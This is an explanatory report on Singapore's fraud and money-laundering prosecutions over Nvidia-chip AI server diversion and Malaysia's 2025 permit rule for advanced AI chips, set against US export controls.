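# How Singapore and Malaysia acted against the diversion of Nvidia AI servers from 2025

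## Why do Nvidia servers bound for Asia pass through Singapore and Malaysia?

In 2025 Singapore and Malaysia each took legal action against the diversion of AI servers, which means sending them to a user or country other than the one the buyer named. In February Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that went on to Malaysia and may have contained chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Those charges remain allegations. In July Malaysia began requiring permits for advanced US-origin AI chips leaving its territory. The United States has restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022, and officials in Washington suspected that some were reaching Chinese buyers through Southeast Asia.

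The servers pass through the two countries mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025), the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, says that Singapore's trade is three times its gross domestic product and that thousands of international companies run regional or global headquarters there. Malaysia, a short drive away across a causeway, has attracted large investments in data centres. US export rules also played a part. Until November 2026, a seller could generally ship Nvidia's best chips to either country without a US licence but needed one to ship them to China, so anyone who wanted to get the chips to China unlawfully had a motive to name Singapore or Malaysia as the destination.

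### From chip to data centre

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company first built to draw images in computer games. They also suit AI because they can do many small calculations at once. An AI server is a computer that holds several GPUs, a conventional central processor and a chip that manages data traffic. Data centre operators link large numbers of these servers and either use the computing power themselves or rent it out.

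Nvidia designs its chips, and other companies manufacture them. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company and Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its memory suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble and test its products. Most of this work happens in Asia. Server companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into complete machines and sell them under their own names.

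Nvidia deals directly with only some of its customers. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts for the year to January 2026, separates direct customers, such as server makers, distributors and cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy through them. A mid-sized data-centre operator in Malaysia would probably be an indirect customer. It might order servers from a reseller in Singapore, and the reseller would order them from Dell or Supermicro, which buy the chips from Nvidia. The operator may then rent the servers to somebody else, so the end user can be three or four contracts away from Nvidia.

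Sellers in this chain depend on what buyers tell them. Washington expects them to check their customers, and a server maker can ask a reseller where a machine is going and who will use it, but it cannot directly see what happens after the next sale. In Singapore's criminal case, the suspects allegedly misled server suppliers about the end users before shipping the machines from Singapore to Malaysia, according to the market research firm TrendForce, which said the servers under investigation were from Dell and Supermicro. The chain of resale could also be long. A set of charges from November 2026 concerns 917 servers that two companies allegedly bought from a third, Aperia International, in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

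### US controls on chips for China, 2022 to 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has tightened its rules on advanced chips in stages since October 2022. In August 2022, the government had already told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the A100 and the H100, its strongest data-centre chips at the time, to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) or Russia. The requirement also covered servers and any other systems containing these chips. By February 2025 Nvidia had not received a licence to ship these products to China, so the requirement had amounted to a ban.

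Nvidia responded with slower versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. In October 2023 BIS restricted those too by setting new performance thresholds. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip scores 8,000 whether it does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 500 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so a designer gains nothing by switching number formats.

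The October 2023 rules also required sellers to get a licence for more destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They needed one, too, for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the buyer itself was somewhere else. Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list of destinations, so a Singaporean company could buy H100 servers without a US licence, while the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company could not. The Singaporean company still needed a US licence to send its servers on to China.

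In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements worldwide. The law firm Steptoe notes that it would also have imposed the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen were in the top tier. About 150, including Singapore, were in the second and faced a national cap on chips, though companies that BIS approved as "validated end users" could import outside the cap. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

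They never had to, because on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told enforcement staff not to apply it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on companies and the damage to relations with the dozens of countries in the second tier. On the same day, BIS published guidance on protecting supply chains against diversion and a warning about the use of American chips to train Chinese AI models. The Diffusion Rule was not enforced, but it was not formally removed either until the US rule of November 2026 eliminated most of it. Until then, companies could not be sure which of its provisions still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues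 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Controls on China grew stricter during 2025 and then loosened a little. Nvidia had been selling another reduced chip there, the H20, without needing a licence. On 9 April the US government told the company that the H20 now required one. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders that no longer had a market (Nvidia, 2025). In August the government licensed some H20 sales, and officials said they expected 15% or more of the revenue in return. Nvidia earned about $60 million under those licences, compared with $4.6 billion from the H20 in the quarter that ended in April. A licence for small quantities of a stronger chip, the H200, came only in February 2026.

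### What the law calls each movement of a server

If a company in California sells an H100 server to a reseller in Singapore and flies it there, the shipment is an export from the United States. If the reseller then sends the server to a data centre in Malaysia, Singapore customs treats the shipment as an export from Singapore, while US law treats it as a re-export, a movement of US-controlled goods from one foreign country to another. If the data centre then sells the server to another company in Malaysia, US rules count the sale as an in-country transfer, even though the server crosses no border. Morrison Foerster's account of the BIS regulations distinguishes these three categories, and each can require a licence.

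US export controls can apply to a server that has never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends its controls to goods that companies abroad make with American technology. A server assembled in Taiwan from chips made there can therefore need US permission to be shipped from Singapore to Shanghai.

If the Californian company instead sells directly to the Malaysian data centre, without a reseller, the server passes through Singapore without being bought or used there. This is a transshipment if the server moves from an aircraft to a lorry in Singapore, and a transit if it stays aboard the same vessel or vehicle. The difference matters because Singapore's law on strategic goods has separate offences for export, transshipment and transit without a required permit, and Malaysia's permit rule of July 2025 covers all three,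 according to the law firm Baker Botts.

Remote access moves no goods, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. A company in Shanghai can open an account with the Malaysian data centre, send its data over the network, train a model on the server and download the result. BIS warned about such use in May 2025 but did not write a specific licence requirement for data centres that provide it until November 2026.

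### Why an American control does not bind Singapore or Malaysia

An export control is a national law. A government can punish companies within its reach and cut off foreigners who break its rules, but it cannot order another country's customs service to stop a shipment. So states agree on common control lists, and each writes them into its own law. Singapore's list, which has legal force under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, is aligned with those of four international arrangements: the Wassenaar Arrangement, for conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses; the Australia Group, for chemical and biological weapons; the Missile Technology Control Regime; and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

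US controls on AI chips are not based on any such agreement. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that they were an example of unilateral controls, which a country imposes outside the multilateral regimes. He said in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025) that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce them. Balakrishnan added that some 200 countries could each issue their own controls, and that Singapore was not bound to enforce those either.

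The claim that these chips appear on no multilateral list is based on Tan's classification. An entry-by-entry comparison of the lists with Nvidia's catalogue would be stronger evidence. The Wassenaar list has a category for computers, and a particular server might fall under one of its entries on other grounds. Still, no member of parliament who questioned the two ministers disputed that the American restrictions were unilateral.

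A company therefore did not break Singapore's law on strategic goods merely by sending a server somewhere the United States had forbidden. But Balakrishnan said the government would act on "evasion, deception, false declarations or even mis-accounting". The ministers also expected companies to take foreign controls into account where these applied to their business, and Singapore Customs would help American investigators as far as Singapore's own law allowed.

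### Where Nvidia sends the bill and where it sends the goods

Nvidia's accounts made Singapore look like a far larger market than it was. In the three months to October 2024, customers with a Singapore billing address provided 22% of its revenue. Tan told parliament that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1%, and Heijmans (2025) confirms that he was describing the same quarter.

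Multinational companies often centralise their purchasing in one office, whatever the destination of the goods. Nvidia said that many American and European customers used their Singapore entities to buy chips for products destined for the United States and other Western countries, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025) repeated this explanation. The chips that did arrive in Singapore went mainly to large enterprises, cloud companies and the government. Jamus Lim, an opposition member of parliament, accepted that recording sales this way was legitimate accounting but warned that such a lopsided headline figure invited action against Singapore. Balakrishnan saw nothing unusual in it for a trading hub.

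Revenue billed to Singapore rose from $2.3 billion in Nvidia's 2023 fiscal year to $23.7 billion in the year to January 2025, faster than in any other location, according to *Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lim, 2025). The later figure was 18% of the company's total revenue of $130.5 billion. Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at less than 2% of revenue for the year, or less than $2.6 billion, which could still include many servers. This doesn't conflict with Tan's figure, since the two cover different periods and both are upper limits.

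In the first half of Nvidia's 2026 fiscal year, orders from US-based customers generated more than 99% of the controlled data-centre computing revenue billed to Singapore, according to a company filing quoted by the technology site Wccftech. Soon afterwards, Nvidia stopped listing Singapore separately in its accounts because it began to sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters.

The company also recalculated earlier years' revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. For the year to January 2025, customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for only $4.4 billion. At least $19.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore must therefore have come from companies with headquarters in those three places. Most of the reclassified revenue moved to the United States, but China's total also rose, from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. The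 accounts do not show how much of that increase was billed to Singapore or which chips it paid for, and Chinese companies could lawfully buy Nvidia products that fell below the export-control thresholds.

These percentages are a poor guide to diversion because they count only Nvidia's own sales. When Dell or Supermicro builds Nvidia's chips into servers and sells them to a reseller in Singapore, Nvidia records its sale to Dell or Supermicro but not the delivery to Singapore. The servers in the fraud case came from suppliers like these, so they could have passed through Singapore without adding to Tan's 1%.

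## What has Singapore charged, and why as fraud?

By mid-November 2026, Singapore had charged five people and six companies in cases involving AI servers. Four of the people and four of the companies face fraud charges, mostly for allegedly misleading server makers about who would use the machines. The fifth person and the other two companies face money-laundering charges over the later purchase of 917 servers. None of the charges is for exporting a chip without a permit. No court appears to have ruled on any of the charges.

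### The tip-off and the first arrests

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off. K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and for law, told reporters on 3 March 2025 that the tip had not come from any government and that the United States had made no request in the matter (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Officers found possible breaches of Singapore's own laws and carried out raids on 26 February 2025.

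The police arrested nine people. The next day prosecutors charged three of them with fraud by false representation: Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, both Singaporeans, and Li Ming, a Chinese national. Wei was chief executive of Aperia International, a Singapore company that bought servers, and Woon was its head of sales. By 6 March each of them faced two counts. The Edge Singapore reported that 22 individuals and companies were under investigation.

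Shanmugam said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which had then sent them to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. He said that the servers might contain Nvidia chips, but that he could not put it more strongly. Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information, and he warned that the final form of the charges would depend on their answers. By July 2026, the authorities thought the servers most likely contained items under US export control, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026).

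Prosecutors told the court early on that the case involved US$390 million. This figure measures the scale of the business under investigation, not the value of what reached China.

Reporters at the press conference also asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company whose free assistant had caused American technology stocks to fall in January 2025. US officials were investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore and elsewhere, and local media linked the arrests to that inquiry. Tan (2026) still made the connection in November 2026, writing in the Straits Times article *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* that the case came to light after the American investigation. The government has not confirmed any link. Shanmugam called the case "unrelated" to the speculation about US export controls. He seems to have meant that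 it started independently, since he went on to say that the servers might contain controlled items. When asked directly about China and DeepSeek, he replied that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that he did not want to speculate further.

### How the case grew in 2026

The next charge came more than a year later, on 2 April 2026, when prosecutors accused Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, of conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) identifies the supplier as the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V. The police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three executives dishonestly told Dell that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers.

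In July prosecutors added charges involving two more suppliers, Supermicro and the Taiwanese company Asus. They also charged companies for the first time. Three belonged to the Aperia group: Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II). The fourth, Luxuriate Your Life, was a separate company that Li allegedly controlled. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), Li made false statements to Supermicro twice in November 2023. He allegedly claimed to work for Luxuriate Your Life and said that it would keep the machines and rent them out.

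The police also barred the sale or transfer of a house worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. The house is a "good class bungalow", Singapore's term for a large detached home in one of its most exclusive residential areas. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei bought it between July and October 2024, allegedly with more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

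On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe, a Chinese national, with 41 counts of money laundering. Shi had been a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Prosecutors also charged both companies, which allegedly bought servers from Aperia International.

The table combines the July police statements with the November charges, as EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports them. The maximum penalties are per charge.

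| Accused | Charges | Alleged conduct | Maximum penalty per charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun, then chief executive of the Aperia group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | Conspired to tell Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user; received proceeds and used some to buy a house | Fraud: 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. Money laundering: 10 years, a fine of S$500,000, or both |
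| Aaron Woon Guo Jie, then head of sales, and Jenny Lim, then chief financial officer | 8 of fraud and 1 of money laundering each | Took part in the same conspiracy; received proceeds in personal bank accounts | As for Wei |
| Li Ming, alleged controller of Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud | Misled Supermicro about the company's plans and his own position | 20 years, a fine, or both |
| Li Ming | 1 of fraudulent trading | Knowingly took part in running the company for a fraudulent purpose | 7 years, a fine of S$15,000, or both |
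| Li Ming | 1 of abetting computer misuse | Helped another person gain unauthorised access to a company's bank account | 2 years, a fine of S$5,000, or both |
| Li Ming | 1 of abetting a breach of a director's duties | Helped the director of another company to neglect his duties | 12 months or a fine of S$5,000 |
| Aperia International, Aperia Cloud Services (II) and A-Speed Infotech | 5, 2 and 1 of fraud | Made the false end-user statements through their officers | A fine |
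| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud | Made false statements to Supermicro through Li | A fine |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of money laundering | Consented to the purchase of 917 servers by Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 10 years, a fine of S$500,000, or both |
| NJ Global Financial and Superphi | 35 and 6 of money laundering | Bought the servers with reasonable grounds to believe they were the benefits of fraud | A fine of S$1 million or twice the value of the benefits, whichever is greater |

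### Pleas and court dates

None of the first four accused had entered a plea by 1 July 2026, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. Five days later, Wei pleaded not guilty. *Сінгапур висунув нові звинувачення у справі про шахрайство з чіпами Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the hearing, adds that his bail rose by S$450,000 to more than S$1.2 million. Woon and Lim had not yet indicated how they would plead. The Edge Singapore reports that Li had not either.

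Wei's lawyers, from the firm WongPartnership, said that he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge. They stressed that the deals involved suppliers and customers in several countries, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, which may be an early sign of the defence. US rules on these chips did change several times between late 2023 and early 2025, and a company might have been confused about what a supplier's form required, but those changes would not make an untrue statement about the end user true.

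The court scheduled Wei and the three companies for pre-trial conferences on 14 August 2026, where lawyers and the court would prepare the cases for trial. The cases against all four of the earlier accused were still pending in mid-November, according to *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026). Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

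### The offence in section 424B

The fraud charges come under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code. The section came into force on 28 July 2023, after a delay to set up a way for individuals to recover common, smaller losses, such as those from online shopping (Rajah & Tann, 2023). The earliest statements in the server case allegedly date from November 2023. Prosecutors would have needed an older offence for statements made before the section took effect.

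Under the statute, as reproduced in LawPlayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 424B*, a person commits the offence by "fraudulently or dishonestly" making a false representation. The section also covers people who hide information they have a legal duty to disclose, or who abuse a position of financial trust, but the server case is about false representation.

Suppose a manager in Singapore orders 20 servers from Dell and writes that her company will run them in its own data centre in Singapore, but she has already agreed to sell them to a trader who will move them to Malaysia. Prosecutors would have to prove three things.

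1. **She made a representation.** The definitions, also on LawPlayer, cover statements of fact or law, including statements about anyone's state of mind. This matters because the servers have not gone anywhere yet. Her sentence is about the future, but it also tells Dell what her company intends now. A representation can be implied, and typing it into an online order form counts even if no person at Dell ever reads it.

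2. **The representation was false.** It must be untrue or misleading, and she must know that it is, or that it might be. A literally true statement can therefore be enough. If she told Dell only that the servers were going to Malaysia, while knowing that the trader would send them on to Shanghai, prosecutors could argue that she had misled it.

3. **She acted fraudulently or dishonestly.** Under the Penal Code, dishonesty includes intending to cause a wrongful gain for one person or a wrongful loss to another. An honest mistake about the end user would not qualify.

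The defence probably has the most room to contest the dishonesty element. Dell received its price, so it did not lose money as victims of ordinary fraud do. Prosecutors could answer that the buyer gained machines it would not otherwise have got, and that Dell unknowingly took on the risk of breaching US export law. A court would still have to accept that the buyer intended this, or that the conduct was dishonest on some other basis.

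Section 424B expressly does not require prosecutors to show that the false statement was material, meaning important enough to affect the transaction. They also do not have to show that Dell believed it. Cheating, the older offence in section 415 of the Penal Code, is more demanding. One form of it requires a deception that induces somebody to hand over property, as IRB Law's *Cheating under Penal Code 1871* explains. Shanmugam described fraud to reporters as making false statements to induce someone to act in a way they otherwise would not, which fits cheating better than section 424B.

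Prosecutors also allege that Wei, Woon and Lim conspired. If prosecutors prove that the three agreed on the plan, they need not show that each of them wrote to Dell. The companies face charges because the executives allegedly made the statements as their key officers.

### How money-laundering charges reach later buyers

Singapore has charged Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial under a 1992 law on confiscating the benefits of crime. The alleged benefits are the servers themselves. Shi is not accused of telling Dell, Supermicro or Asus anything.

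Prosecutors treat the servers as the benefits of fraud because Aperia International allegedly obtained them by lying about their end user. Superphi and NJ Global then allegedly acquired 917 of them between May 2024 and February 2025, with reasonable grounds to believe that they came from the fraud. Shi, a key officer of both companies, allegedly consented to the purchases, as CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) also reports. Shi and the company that bought the servers were each charged once per transaction, with 35 charges against NJ Global and six against Superphi.

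Prosecutors used the same law against the Aperia executives for money they allegedly received themselves. Woon and Lim each acquired about S$1.2 million, including about S$1 million in alleged criminal proceeds. Wei acquired S$5.8 million, including S$3.2 million in alleged criminal proceeds, in addition to the money for the house.

The charges against the later buyers are more significant for the server trade. A reseller can no longer assume it is safe because someone else filled in the supplier's form. Its own knowledge now matters, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than actual knowledge. A reseller has an obvious reason to ask questions if it knows that Dell sells a type of server only to named end users, and then buys dozens of them from a company that was supposed to be the end user.

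The two companies could also face large fines. Boult puts the value of the purchases at more than US$100 million, or over US$109,000 per server on average. If a court treated the full price as the benefit, the maximum fines would total more than US$200 million.

But this part of the case depends on the alleged fraud. If Aperia's statements were true, or false but not dishonest, the servers would not be the benefits of that crime, and the 41 charges against Shi would have no basis. Singapore would also find it much harder to prosecute a Malaysian or Chinese company further along the chain than Superphi and NJ Global, which were companies in Singapore.

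### Why the Strategic Goods (Control) Act did not supply the charge

The permit requirements of Singapore's export-control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follow Singapore's own control list. A unilateral American restriction does not add anything to that list, so it did not by itself create a permit requirement for the servers that left Singapore.

The Act also has a catch-all control, which covers unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that they will be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that carry them. To use this control, prosecutors would need evidence connecting the servers to such a weapons programme. A buyer's plan to train a commercial AI model would not be enough.

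So prosecutors looked for conduct that was criminal under Singapore law regardless of what the US had banned. Tan See Leng had signalled this approach in parliament nine days before the first charges. According to AsiaOne's report on Shi, he promised action against any company using "deceptive or dishonest practices" to evade export controls that applied to it. The July 2026 charges come from five statutes on general crime, the benefits of crime, insolvency, computer misuse and companies, none of which is an export-control or customs law.

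In November 2026, the government restated its policy on unilateral controls in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The government added that it does not condone using fraud to evade these controls.

Two Singapore resellers could each send H100 servers through Malaysia to Shanghai and be treated differently under Singapore law. Suppose one told Dell that it would use the servers itself. The other bought them from a trader who asked no questions, and it declared the goods truthfully to customs. Both may have violated US law, but only the reseller that lied to Dell has clearly committed fraud in Singapore. If no seller asked about end users, section 424B would apply to very little of this trade.

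American controls therefore affect Singapore indirectly. They lead server makers to ask who will use the machines, and a dishonest answer is a crime under Singapore law. This probably suits the government, since it can prosecute deception without agreeing to police every restriction another country adopts. Shanmugam said the same approach applied to all of Singapore's trading partners.

The weakness of relying on fraud charges is that a prosecution usually starts after the servers have gone, while a permit system gives officials a chance to examine a shipment before it leaves. Shanmugam told reporters that Singapore's laws were adequate and that the problem was enforcement, though he did not rule out changing the laws if more facts emerged.

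### Who was deceived?

At the March 2025 press conference, a reporter asked Shanmugam what the false representation was and to whom the men had made it. Shanmugam referred to customs-related documents and said that declarations to Singapore's agencies about the servers' ultimate destination might have been inaccurate. In that case, he said, "our agencies would have been defrauded", and this was the basis of the investigation.

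Prosecutors accuse Wei, Woon and Lim of misleading Dell, Supermicro and Asus, and Li of misleading Supermicro. The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) describes the matter as fraud on server suppliers. The police summary of July 2026 lists no charge for a false statement to Singapore Customs.

The difference matters because Dell wants to know who will use a server, while customs wants to know where it is going. A company could therefore deceive Dell without deceiving the state, by falsely telling Dell that it was the end user and then truthfully declaring to customs that the server was leaving for Malaysia.

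Evidence probably explains much of the shift. Dell's Singapore branch could have received the alleged statements in Singapore, and emails and order forms would record them. To prove that a company lied to customs about a final destination, the police would need to know what happened after the servers reached Malaysia. In its November statement, the Ministry of Home Affairs said that the police could not rely on companies' declarations alone and had to check them against records in other countries. In the separate investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge its former chief executive over such declarations.

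### Does the case need proof of where the servers ended up?

The charges involving Aperia do not appear to require proof that the servers left Singapore. The alleged lie was that an Aperia company would be the end user. Prosecutors can prove it false by showing that the executives already planned to sell the servers to somebody else.

If Aperia International sold 917 servers to two other companies in 41 transactions, as the November charges allege, it was not the servers' end user. Prosecutors could establish this from contracts, invoices and bank records in Singapore, without tracing the servers to Malaysia or China.

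Prosecutors would still have to prove what the executives intended when they placed the orders. A company that orders servers for its own use, then loses a customer and sells the surplus a month later, has not lied about its original purpose. That explanation is harder to believe for 41 sales over about nine months than for one. Emails showing that Aperia had a buyer before it placed its order would be stronger evidence than the number of sales.

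The parties could also dispute what "end user" means. A cloud company that installs a server in its data centre and rents out the computing power might reasonably call itself the end user, although its customers run their own programs on the machine. That argument would not help much with servers that Aperia sold outright, but it could matter for any that it kept. The court may have to look closely at the wording of each supplier's form.

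Li's case differs because he allegedly told Supermicro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would lease the servers to others. Prosecutors must show that the company did not intend to keep and lease them, so evidence of a quick resale or shipment abroad would help. They could use company records to disprove the other allegedly false claim, that Li was an employee.

Evidence that the servers were bound for China would still help the prosecution. It would suggest a motive for lying, which matters when a court decides whether the accused acted dishonestly, and it could make the offence look more serious at sentencing. But section 424B does not require prosecutors to prove where the servers ended up.

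### The US case against Supermicro's co-founder

Wally Liaw, the co-founder of Supermicro, one of the alleged victims, is a defendant in a US prosecution over an alleged US$2.5 billion scheme to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. He denies the charges. Another defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*.

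No public evidence indicates that the American case concerns the same servers. It involves more than six times the US$390 million that Singapore's prosecutors cited, so even if the two cases overlap, most of the American total must come from other transactions. Singapore's prosecutors have not accused Supermicro, Dell, Asus or Nvidia of wrongdoing.

If evidence emerged that someone senior at Supermicro knew a Singapore buyer's end-user statement was untrue, it could seriously weaken a cheating case, because a person who knows the truth has not been deceived. A charge under section 424B would be less vulnerable, since the offence is dishonestly making a false representation, whether or not anyone believes it.

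If both sides knew the form was false, a buyer could argue in its defence that it did not intend to mislead Supermicro. Prosecutors could reply that one insider knowing does not mean the whole company knew, and that the buyer meant the form to satisfy staff who checked compliance with export rules. The defence's argument would not affect the charges about Dell and Asus. It matters more to Li and Luxuriate Your Life, because both of their fraud charges concern statements to Supermicro.

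The more immediate problem is getting Supermicro's records. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the company gave investigators only limited cooperation. Singapore's police and prosecutors asked the US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025, and the police have repeated the request several times since that September. The ministry said that, as of 12 November 2026, they had received little information or help regarding the company.

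## What does Malaysia's permit rule require?

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) invoked the catch-all section of the country's export-control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, to bring advanced AI chips under a permit system. A company that wants to send such chips out of or through Malaysia may have to notify the ministry at least 30 days ahead and then obtain a permit. Singapore, by contrast, charged people with deception rather than using its export-control law.

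MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of these chips now needed a permit. But the ministry relied on section 12, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, and a trader's duty under it depends on knowing or suspecting a link to such weapons. It is therefore unclear how many shipments the rule covers.

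### The chips and servers on the list

Vimala Murugan, who administers the Act as strategic trade controller, set out the details in MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). The directive defines chips by their total processing performance (TPP), as the US rules do, and by their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. Its tests overlap, and together they cover a chip with any of the following:

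- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

The density tests cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so it is on the list. If its area were 800 square millimetres, its density would be 2.5 and it would not be on the list. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centres, which is the case for many gaming cards.

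When an exporter notifies the ministry, it gives the control code for its type of product. The "U" codes are for goods not on Malaysia's Strategic Items List, the official list of goods that always need a permit.

| Code | Products |
|---|---|
| 3U090 | Chips that meet the performance tests |
| 4U090 | Computers, electronic assemblies and components containing at least one such chip |
| 5U992 | Mass-market encryption products that meet the tests |
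| 3A001.u, 4A003.u, 4A004.u, 4A005.u, 5A002.u, 5A004.u | Electronics, computers and information-security products that match an entry on the Strategic Items List and also meet the tests |

The codes in the last row describe goods that already match an entry on the Strategic Items List. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check the list, because a server that matches an entry needs a permit regardless of the directive. Some AI servers may match an entry because of their encryption functions, for example, and the uncertainty about section 12 would not affect whether those servers need a permit.

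Baker McKenzie also notes that code 3U090 has the same scope as 3A090, the code for advanced chips in the US regulations. Nvidia's H20 was below the 3A090 thresholds, and the US restricted it separately, so it should fall outside the Malaysian list too.

The announcement was about chips of US origin, but the directive applies to chips from anywhere. It therefore covers Nvidia's chips whether or not they count as US-origin, which is unclear because they are mostly made in Asia and the ministry did not define "US origin".

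### From notice to permit

Section 12 appears as clause 12 of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010*. The clause requires a person to notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting an unlisted item if the authorities have told the person, or the person otherwise knows or has reason to believe, that the item will or may be used for a "restricted activity". The authorities then decide whether to allow the export, and they can make their approval conditional on a permit.

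A restricted activity is one that supports the development, production, use or storage of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems. Taking part in transactions with people who do such work also counts.

The Strategic Trade Secretariat, the ministry's export-licensing office, decides on permit applications for AI chips. It aims to decide on a complete application within five working days, according to MITI's *FAQ* on the Act. An ordinary permit covers one shipment and lasts up to six months. Companies with an approved compliance programme can apply for permits that cover repeated shipments for up to two years. The secretariat considers such requests for AI chips case by case.

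The directive goes beyond section 12 by requiring a permit application to include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's export-control classification. An exporter that needs a US licence and does not have one therefore cannot submit a complete application, although Malaysia does not promise to enforce US rules. The requirement may be the most useful part of the directive for Washington. On its assessment form, the ministry asks for the US licence only "if applicable", so an exporter can presumably still get a permit for a shipment that US law allows without one.

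The rule also covers goods on their way through Malaysia. The bill defines transit as bringing in goods that will leave again, whether or not they are unloaded. It exempts foreign vessels exercising their right of passage under international law, so a container ship that sails through the Strait of Malacca without calling at a Malaysian port would not need a permit. Malaysia's free zones, where companies can process or trade goods under lighter customs rules, are not exempt.

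### Penalties

The maximum penalties depend on what the offender knew. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* gives them as follows.

| Offender | With intent or knowledge | Without intent or knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 10 years in prison, a fine of RM10 million, or both | 5 years in prison, a fine of RM5 million, or both |
| Company | A fine of RM20 million | A fine of RM10 million |

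The duty to notify depends on knowledge or suspicion, but under the bill the higher penalty for this offence depends on knowing that it is unlawful to export the goods without a permit. An exporter that had reason to suspect a weapons link but had never heard of the permit rule would still be guilty, with a lower maximum penalty.

The same figures were minimums in the 2010 bill. Amendments in 2017 turned minimum penalties into maximums in much of the Act, as Yusof (2017), then strategic trade controller, explained to companies in *Strategic Trade Act (Amendment) 2017 Townhall*. His list of amended sections omits section 12, but the ministry's guideline now gives that section's figures as maximums too.

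Under regulations from 2022, officers can offer to settle certain offences out of court for up to half the maximum fine if the public prosecutor agrees in writing, according to a presentation by MITI (2022).

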